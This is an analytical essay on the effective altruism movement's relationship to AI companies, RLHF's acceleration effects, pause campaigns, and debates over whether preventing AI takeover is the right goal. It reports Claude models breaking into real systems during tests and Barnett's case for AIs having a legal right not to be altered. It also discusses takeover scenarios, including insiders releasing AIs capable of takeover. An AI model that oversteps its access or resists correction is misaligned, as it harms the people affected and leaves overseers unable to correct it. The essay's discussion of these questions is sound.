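Worry about AGI played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that AI safety was a large part of his motivation. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to build safe AI. Seven of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher whom McLean interviewed, compared this to people very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

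In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he had first-hand knowledge of that decision because he took part in it.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) provides more evidence, though it was written to answer people who think that AI companies exaggerate the danger to help their business. Alexander points out that the people who run these companies were warning about AI before they started them, many before they had any job in the field. This is a good answer to the charge of marketing, but it also means that some of the people now building the technology started out afraid of it. It doesn't show that fear made them build it, since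 anyone who took AGI seriously in 2010 was likely to find it both exciting and frightening.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from how OpenAI used the money. The funder thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership. The funder also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to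 Amodei's sister Daniela.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI gained mainly from the endorsement, because the money meant little to it. A participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Altman had been glad to have Open Philanthropy involved but would not have minded if it had declined. If so, the money probably did little to speed OpenAI up. The endorsement may have done more, if it persuaded safety-minded researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work.

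It is also unclear what the board seat achieved, since outsiders can rarely tell what difference one director makes. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, later sat on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings without a vote. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report in which Moskovitz said that he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He now thinks that Anthropic, which his investment helped to start, should slow down, and that its rivals should too.

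### Christiano's work on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety research that also made AI more useful. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

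In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had always expected the method to fail on AI whose actions people can't evaluate, and wanted to develop better methods. But he argued that few researchers would work on fixing RLHF's flaws until someone had built it. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

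Critics said that RLHF made AI more profitable and therefore brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought that faster progress later would cancel most of any delay, because investors hold back when AI looks less capable than it is, but once they notice their mistake, progress is faster and more abrupt. He compared making AI worse at doing what people want to lobbying against a better tax system so that the public will hate taxes more.

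In a footnote that he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Christiano was underestimating the impact of ChatGPT, which was then two months old. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of that impact, and estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, partly by setting off a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano called this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion, after which Christiano was probably happy to agree.

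Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about timelines. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought companies would spend much of the new money directly on trying to build AGI. If RLHF is credited with half of Habryka's estimate, it brought powerful AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks.

Christiano and Habryka had little evidence about how much RLHF had contributed. Christiano had seen comparisons between a model trained with it and one trained without it, and the differences were real but modest. Soon afterwards, Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney, apparently trained without RLHF, which behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". But another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF lacked some of its faults.

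Effective altruists who multiply small probabilities by huge outcomes can't ignore the loss of even a few weeks of preparation time. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and an extra year of preparation would lower it by two percentage points. The table shows the effect of losing preparation time under these assumptions.

| Powerful AI arrives earlier by | Increase in risk | Expected deaths | Share of the risk the research must remove to break even |
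| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 0.016 points | 1.3 million | 0.08% |
| 4 weeks | 0.15 points | 12 million | 0.8% |
| 8 weeks | 0.31 points | 25 million | 1.5% |
| 16 weeks | 0.62 points | 49 million | 3.1% |

Christiano would probably say that these estimates overstate the harm. If a breakthrough comes a week early, the safety research it prompts also starts a week early, so the lost week comes from the period before the breakthrough, when less of that research was being done. He noted that there was little of it in 2018. Nobody has measured how much RLHF reduced the risk, so the estimates of acceleration alone can't show whether the work did more harm than good.

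Christiano himself thought critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. He thought the stronger argument for harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models in the first place.

### Elmore's case for a pause

Holly Elmore worked on animal welfare before she turned to AI in 2023, and she now runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. She argues that the AI safety movement has relied almost entirely on an "inside game" of taking jobs at AI companies, cooperating with them to get access to their models, and quietly seeking influence in government. She says it has neglected the "outside game" of protests, open letters and pressure from voters.

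Elmore's model is the animal welfare movement, which combines negotiation with protest. The Humane League does both with food companies, while more radical activists break into factory farms and film the conditions. Companies are more willing to make a deal with moderate campaigners when the alternative is worse publicity. She also thinks the inside game confuses people, because it seems strange to help build a dangerous technology to protect everyone from it.

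She wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on the most advanced models, until it is safe to continue. Companies would have to show that their products are safe, whereas today critics have to show that they are dangerous. She thinks governments could enforce a moratorium because few companies can afford to train such models and nearly all depend on Nvidia chips. In 2023 polls, 51% to 61% of Americans supported a pause. "Pause AI" is also a simpler demand than "align AI", and harder to distort.

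Elmore concedes that campaigning could turn AI into a partisan issue. She also takes seriously the objection that a pause might end with a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. Researchers could keep improving algorithms even if governments limited how much computing power companies can use. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after a four-year pause the same computers could do 16 times as much. The next large training run might then produce something far more capable than anyone had tested. She suggests raising the limit gradually on a fixed schedule, and expects a pause to be worthwhile anyway because it gives researchers more time.

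### McLean's interviews on the companies and a pause

McLean interviewed the 17 experts, including Elmore, between March 2023 and February 2024. Five of them thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Three complained that the field was too cosy with these companies. Many safety researchers work for them, have a financial interest in their success, and may be barred by contract from criticising them, even after leaving.

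But three of the experts named campaigning for a pause as a mistake, and only one supported it. Nora Belrose, who later worked with Pope on the critique of counting arguments, thought a pause would make alignment research worse by forcing researchers to test their ideas on weak models. She also thought it would push AI development into countries or organisations with looser rules, and make a sudden leap in AI capabilities more likely once the pause ended. Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had made governments pay attention to AI.

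McLean asked an open question and counted how many experts brought up each subject, so these numbers don't measure support for a pause, and most of the experts may have had no firm view on one. He also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody was available from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The interviews show that some senior people in the field shared Elmore's worry about the companies without accepting her remedy. Filan pointed out that environmentalists mostly oppose oil companies from outside, while AI safety advocates mostly work from inside, and he found it hard to tell which way was better at bringing about change.

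### Has the movement lost its independence?

Since those interviews, more of the movement's leading figures have joined the industry. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* criticises Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, for playing down the company's links to effective altruism. She told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term, although she is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025.

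In November, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, even though he thought the kind of technology Anthropic builds had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore responded with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her. Five months earlier, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she had accused effective altruists of "a serious courage problem". She said they were afraid to oppose AI companies, and that many cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world.

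In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she gives the annual budget of her own organisation, PauseAI US, as $440,000, for a staff of three. Coefficient Giving committed about 800 times as much to AI safety in 2025. The gap fits her complaint but doesn't prove it, because a funder might sincerely think, as three of McLean's experts do, that campaigning for a pause is a mistake.

The events of autumn 2026 are partial evidence against her argument. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company's research staff in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".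 Moskovitz publicly asked the company to slow down. Close ties had not silenced these people, although Coxon had already left Anthropic and Adler had worked for a rival.

### The founders' billions

Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its stock market listing, which made its founders very rich. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. An estimate from before the listing valued these pledges at about $37.8 billion in total, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever paid out.

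Some of this money will probably go to poverty and animal welfare, because many of Anthropic's early employees became effective altruists before AI was the movement's main concern. A participant in the 2026 discussion of Matthews's retraction argued that the movement's early interest in AI could therefore be hugely important for those causes.

But the company's effect on the risk of extinction could outweigh this benefit. At $5,000 per life, $37.8 billion in donations would save about 7.6 million people, if charities could spend that much without becoming less cost-effective. If the founding of Anthropic raised the chance of extinction by just 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be eight million lives. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, it would save eight million lives in expectation, in addition to those saved by the donations.

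The money could also make the movement less independent. Anthropic's market value was $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and has since fallen towards $1 trillion. A foundation that held $10 billion of its shares that evening would now have roughly $6 billion. If such a foundation funded a successful campaign to slow AI down, it could lose billions of dollars of its own endowment. Charities that hope for a grant may also choose not to criticise Anthropic, even if the foundation doesn't forbid it.

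Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. This removes their personal conflict of interest, but the non-profit still gains when the share price rises. A foundation can avoid the problem by selling its shares soon after receiving them. Grantees can protect themselves by also raising money from donors with no stake in AI.

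### Which replies rest on evidence?

Defenders of the movement often reply that somebody would have built AGI anyway. There is good evidence that somebody would have tried. Google researchers invented the transformer, and Google had trained large language models of its own before ChatGPT came out. But this reply leaves out timing. If the movement's influence brought the race forward by two years, the world had two fewer years to prepare, even if the race was inevitable.

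The evidence on RLHF is mixed. Habryka pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily, had set up the method by the time ChatGPT was released. Christiano answered that other companies had no commercial reason to do so earlier. Both could be right, in which case Christiano's work sped up RLHF by a few years but AI as a whole by much less.

Another reply is that cautious developers can set standards for the rest, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". The best evidence is that Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safety measures to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed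 him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

So far these are mostly words, and Anthropic's record is not clearly better than its rivals'. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Elmore also warned in 2023 that the public might see safety advocates inside the industry as seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from competition. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the same phrase for Amodei's plan.

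The reply also depends on Anthropic staying cautious now that it has public shareholders. Fortune reports that a trust elects most of the board, and that the trust's members may not directly own the company's shares. It also reports that the founders keep a majority of the votes on almost everything else, even after giving their shares away. This protects the founders from investors who want faster growth, but nobody outside can overrule the founders if they want faster growth themselves. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a former employee who doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power". The trust has yet to face a public test, such as a dispute over delaying a profitable model.

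Finally, even if the movement sped up AI in the past, it does not follow that its present work is harmful. Someone who thinks Open Philanthropy should never have given OpenAI a grant can still want independent tests of OpenAI's models today, since refusing to fund the tests would not undo the grant.

But some current safety work resembles the work that critics blame. Christiano expected improvements on RLHF to keep making AI more useful, and so to face the same objections. Such research is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than it adds by speeding up progress. Tests that only reveal dangers, and campaigns for regulation, do much less to help companies build stronger models. Donors who accept the criticism therefore have no reason to abandon AI safety, but they should be very wary of funding another cautious company to compete at the frontier.

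## Is preventing an AI takeover the right aim?

Even if powerful AI does exactly what people want, the future could contain enormous suffering or fall far short of its potential. Some effective altruists therefore doubt that keeping people in charge of AI is the most important goal, though they accept that AI will matter a great deal. They disagree about what to aim for instead, mostly because they disagree about what makes a future good.

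### Vinding's case for changing values

Magnus Vinding, who gives priority to reducing suffering, wrote *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) as an almost paragraph-by-paragraph reply to Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Gloor argued that a superintelligent AI would probably preserve its goals for millions or even billions of years and spread through space to pursue them. If those goals were bad, it might create vast numbers of minds that suffer, for instance as workers or in simulations of evolution. Gloor concluded that anyone who wants to reduce suffering should try to influence AI's goals.

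Vinding doubts that a single machine could become so dominant. Like Grace, he argues that people owe much of their power to technology and cooperation, so better thinking alone would add less than Gloor assumes. If everyone had an IQ of 200 tomorrow, their cars would be no faster and their power plants no more efficient. Vinding thinks Gloor's arguments don't make a takeover by one machine more likely than about 1 in 1,000.

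He adds that people may already be close to the limit of many skills. He cites estimates that a perfect chess player would have a rating of about 3,600. The best human rating ever is 2,882, and a beginner's is about 800. But people could be close to the limit and still lose almost every game, because a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2% of the available points in their games.

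To illustrate the disagreement, Vinding divides Gloor's argument into eight steps and multiplies made-up probabilities for them. The product is 77% with the probabilities he assigns to Gloor and about 1 in 26 million with his own. Giving each step 75% would yield 10%, which Vinding thinks is still too low for the scenario to dominate altruists' priorities. That doesn't follow, since a 10% chance of something that determines the whole future could easily deserve more attention than anything else.

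Vinding's better argument doesn't depend on these odds. All of Gloor's scenarios could also happen with people in charge, and he thinks people are much more likely than a rogue AI to settle space. He imagines the United States and China continuing their race for growth beyond Earth. Preventing an AI takeover would do nothing about the suffering this might cause.

Vinding therefore favours promoting concern for suffering and widening people's moral circles, meaning the range of beings whose interests they take seriously. He thinks this would help no matter who ends up with the most power, and would also do good in the short term. He argues that ideas such as Christianity, Islam, communism and liberalism have mattered as much as important technologies.

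Gloor had suggested institutions as a way to influence the distant future without predicting it in detail. People still live under the US Constitution, and the founders of the League of Nations helped shape the United Nations. Gloor thought an AI's goals would last longer than any institution. Vinding replies that an AI's values might also drift, for instance because of competition. If so, building good institutions looks better by comparison.

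Changing values is hard, though, and Vinding's examples are among the few ideas that succeeded on a large scale. Some of his doubts about AI also look wrong now. In 2018, he listed meaningful conversation among the things computers couldn't do. But his point about suffering in a future run by people doesn't depend on AI being weak. In a later post, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he argues that even someone who expects AI to dominate the future need not conclude that technical research on a sudden takeover is the best response. He would still give AI risk some, perhaps significant, priority, but would shift effort from preventing a takeover to changing values.

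### Could a near miss be worse than a complete failure?

For someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, some outcomes are worse than human extinction. If an AI killed everyone and filled space with machines that feel nothing, nobody would be left to suffer. Gloor thought this would be much better than some alternatives, including a future in which developers get an AI's values only "half-right".

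For example, developers might try to build an AI that fills the universe with happy minds. If it misjudged happiness, or cared only that the minds existed, it could create astronomical numbers of miserable ones. Even if only a small fraction of the minds were miserable, the total suffering could be huge. An AI with no interest in creating minds would not make this mistake.

Suppose a future under an indifferent AI contains 10 units of suffering, one under a well-aligned AI 1, and a near miss 1,000. Alignment research turns some indifferent futures into well-aligned ones and others into near misses. With these invented figures, the research increases suffering on average if more than about 1 in 111 of the futures it changes become near misses. Further research might then turn the near misses into well-aligned futures, so alignment research could increase suffering at first and reduce it later.

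Nobody knows the real figures, and Gloor still wanted altruists to work on AI. His worry is a reason for different safety work, such as making sure that an AI with slightly wrong values doesn't create minds that suffer. It is a weaker reason for people who care as much about happiness as about suffering, since a future shaped by such an AI might also contain many good lives.

### Barnett on a future run by unaligned AI

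Matthew Barnett, a writer on the movement's forum, challenges a different assumption. Many effective altruists are drawn to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, or of satisfied preferences, whoever has them. Longtermists often use this view to argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that it gives little support to AI safety:

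1. After an asteroid destroyed humanity, there might be no civilisation at all. After an AI takeover, there would probably be a civilisation of AIs.
2. Those AIs could well be conscious. Consciousness probably evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, and most theories of it don't require a biological brain.
3. Unaligned AIs would probably not have random goals. They would learn from human writing and so pick up human ideas about what is valuable.
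4. Humans are not very utilitarian themselves. Most people have no strong wish to fill the universe with happy minds, and when they do bring conscious creatures into existence, it is usually to eat them.

Barnett concludes that unaligned AIs might produce at least as much wellbeing as humans would. He argues that a total utilitarian therefore has no clear reason to prefer a future run by humans.

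| What matters most | Alignment work | Delaying advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total wellbeing, including in the far future | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Survival of the human species for its own sake | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses a real risk to the species |
| People alive now or in the near future | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below 1 in 3 |

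Barnett finds the first and third views the most convincing. He supports useful alignment work because it protects people alive today, but opposes a pause because it could deny them wealth and longer lives. A strict total utilitarian who accepted his argument would have reason to do less AI safety work. One reader commented that this was among their reasons for moving from AI safety to animal welfare.

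The figure of 1 in 3 comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones. In one version, people would accept that risk for much greater wealth. In versions where people are more cautious, they would refuse unless AI also helped them live longer.

But the case for a pause depends on both how high the risk is and how much a pause would reduce it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than would die during the delay. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, but doubts that it would.

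### The replies to Barnett

The first reply on the forum was that total utilitarians should still want people to stay in charge, because people could later hand control to AIs if that turned out to be best, whereas a takeover could not be reversed. Barnett answered that this favours the values of the human species for no good reason. Delay also has a drawback, since people alive now would die and another generation would replace them. The option to hand over control is valuable only if whoever is in charge would use it well.

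A commenter who works in AI safety argued, against Barnett, that most wellbeing in the far future would come from somebody deliberately creating good lives. These could be far more numerous and far better than the lives of AIs that work to produce goods, so the commenter thought we should ask whether people or unaligned AIs are more likely to try to create them. The commenter expected thoughtful people to converge on views closer to the commenter's own than an AI's would be, but didn't set out the full case. Barnett replied that happiness counts equally whether someone creates it selfishly or altruistically.

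Another commenter gave a simple model with a million sets of values that someone with human ideas about morality could have. People actually hold 1,000 of these sets, including yours. An aligned AI gives each of those 1,000 equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the whole million, so the expected weight of yours is only 1/1,000,000. By your own standards, the aligned AI is 1,000 times better.

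The model is partly consistent with Barnett's third premise, since even its unaligned AI shares human ideas about morality. But it assumes that learning from human writing makes the AI no more likely to have values that people actually hold. If an unaligned AI drew half of its values from the 1,000 that people hold, the expected weight on your values would be about 1/2,000, and the aligned AI would be only about twice as good. So the answer depends largely on how close an unaligned AI's values are to those of real people.

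Barnett compared unaligned AIs with future generations, who will also have different values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it could disappear again even without AI. The commenter with the model agreed that this was a worry, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

Barnett's argument weakens one common defence of AI safety, because total utilitarians can't simply treat an AI takeover like an asteroid strike. But it barely affects the case based on the eight billion people alive now.

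### Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns in his commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. If AIs could turn resources into pleasure far more efficiently than people can, total utilitarianism would favour giving them nearly everything. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the remaining 0.01%.

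Hendrycks's main scenario starts with a public vote to keep humans in control of AI. Utilitarians inside an AI company might think this sacrificed too much future wellbeing, and release AIs capable of taking over. They could do so without wanting extinction, if they considered the risk worth taking. He suggests that the US government could eventually block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" as AI does more of the companies' research.

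Hendrycks has been close to the movement but denies belonging to it. According to the forum post *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, he took part in an 80,000 Hours programme and has accepted $13 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation. A commenter who had also taken money from the movement without being an effective altruist saw nothing dishonest in Hendrycks's denial.

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, forum members replied that the movement is almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. Utilitarians can also favour human control because they doubt that AIs will be conscious, or fear that AIs will suffer. Even someone who wants happy AIs to inherit the universe would have to solve alignment, since a misaligned AI might not care about anybody's wellbeing.

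Members also objected that a moral theory isn't wrong just because most people dislike its conclusions. For example, impartiality would once have required slave owners to free their slaves. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory in which people give more weight to those they are more closely connected with. One member noted that in the paper on it, the family dog gets about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

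Hendrycks shows that some people hold the views he fears, but he gives no example of anyone acting on them at an AI company. He relies on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Still, a few people with enough access could do great damage. His warning is a reason to do more safety work, and to aim it at the people who build AI as well as at the AI itself.

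### MacAskill on better futures

William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can, wants people to remain in the picture but thinks survival is only half of the problem. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a series, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as high a priority as survival. The basic model is a product:

expected value of the future = S × F

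S is the chance that we avoid a future worth almost nothing, whether from extinction or another cause. F is the value of the future if we avoid that, as a percentage of the best future we could feasibly reach. The table uses illustrative figures from Forethought's essay.

| | S | F | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Remove all risk to survival | 100% | 10% | 10% |
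| Improve surviving futures slightly | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Make surviving futures as good as possible | 80% | 100% | 80% |

In the example, removing the 20% risk to survival adds 2 percentage points, while making surviving futures as good as possible adds 72, or 36 times as much. If survival were 99% likely but surviving futures had only 1% of the value they could have, the second gain would be almost 10,000 times the first. In a later discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill said he puts the risk to survival a little below 20%.

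These figures show how much there is to gain, but a donor also needs to know how much a given amount of work would achieve. At the starting point, raising F by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising S by one point. So survival is the better cause if the same amount of work would raise S by more than eight times as many points as it would raise F. MacAskill thinks work on better futures is more neglected but probably less tractable.

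A forum reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, argues that nobody can be confident about how to improve the world after AGI, because nobody knows what it will look like. A treaty on space signed now, for example, might do harm if superintelligent AI could later have helped people write a better one. The objection applies less strongly to Vinding's work on values, because he recommends work that should also do good in the short term.

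The result also depends on F being low. If surviving futures were already 80% as good as possible, a point of S would be worth as much as a point of F. People who care mainly about those alive today also have little reason to accept the model, because they would count billions of deaths as a catastrophe however mediocre the future might have been. MacAskill's argument supports work on better futures alongside AI safety work, but it is not a reason to abandon AI safety.

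### Whose wishes should AI follow?

People already cause suffering on an enormous scale in factory farms, and AI that did what they wanted might make those farms larger and cheaper to run. Vinding thought AI that served humans and ignored all other beings was a much greater risk than AI that was indifferent to humans. An AI that served only humans would pass most tests of alignment, because it would be doing what its users asked.

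AIs may also be able to suffer. Hendrycks, who opposes letting them replace people, acknowledges that experts now take the possibility seriously and that some models behave as if they feel pain and pleasure, though there is no conclusive proof. If AIs can suffer, even perfectly obedient ones could lead miserable lives. One of Barnett's readers suggested that fear and stress might be useful to an AI at work, as they are to people. In that case, companies might build AIs that suffer because they would be more productive.

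*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues for bringing even unaligned AIs into the legal system and giving them some control of the future, as parents do with children who don't share their values. That could conflict with AI safety, because a legal right not to be altered would make it harder for developers to correct an AI's dangerous goals. But people can protect AIs from suffering without giving them power, just as they can ban cruelty to animals without letting them vote.

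Stopping alignment research wouldn't necessarily help animals or AIs. Developers who can't reliably give an AI a particular goal can't reliably make it care about chickens or other AIs. But a company that cared about neither could also use alignment techniques, so people who worry about animals and AIs have reason to support work on whose interests AI should respect, as well as research on how to make it respect them. Gloor suggested concentrating on the groups most likely to control AI's goals, which today would mean persuading a few companies and the governments that regulate them.
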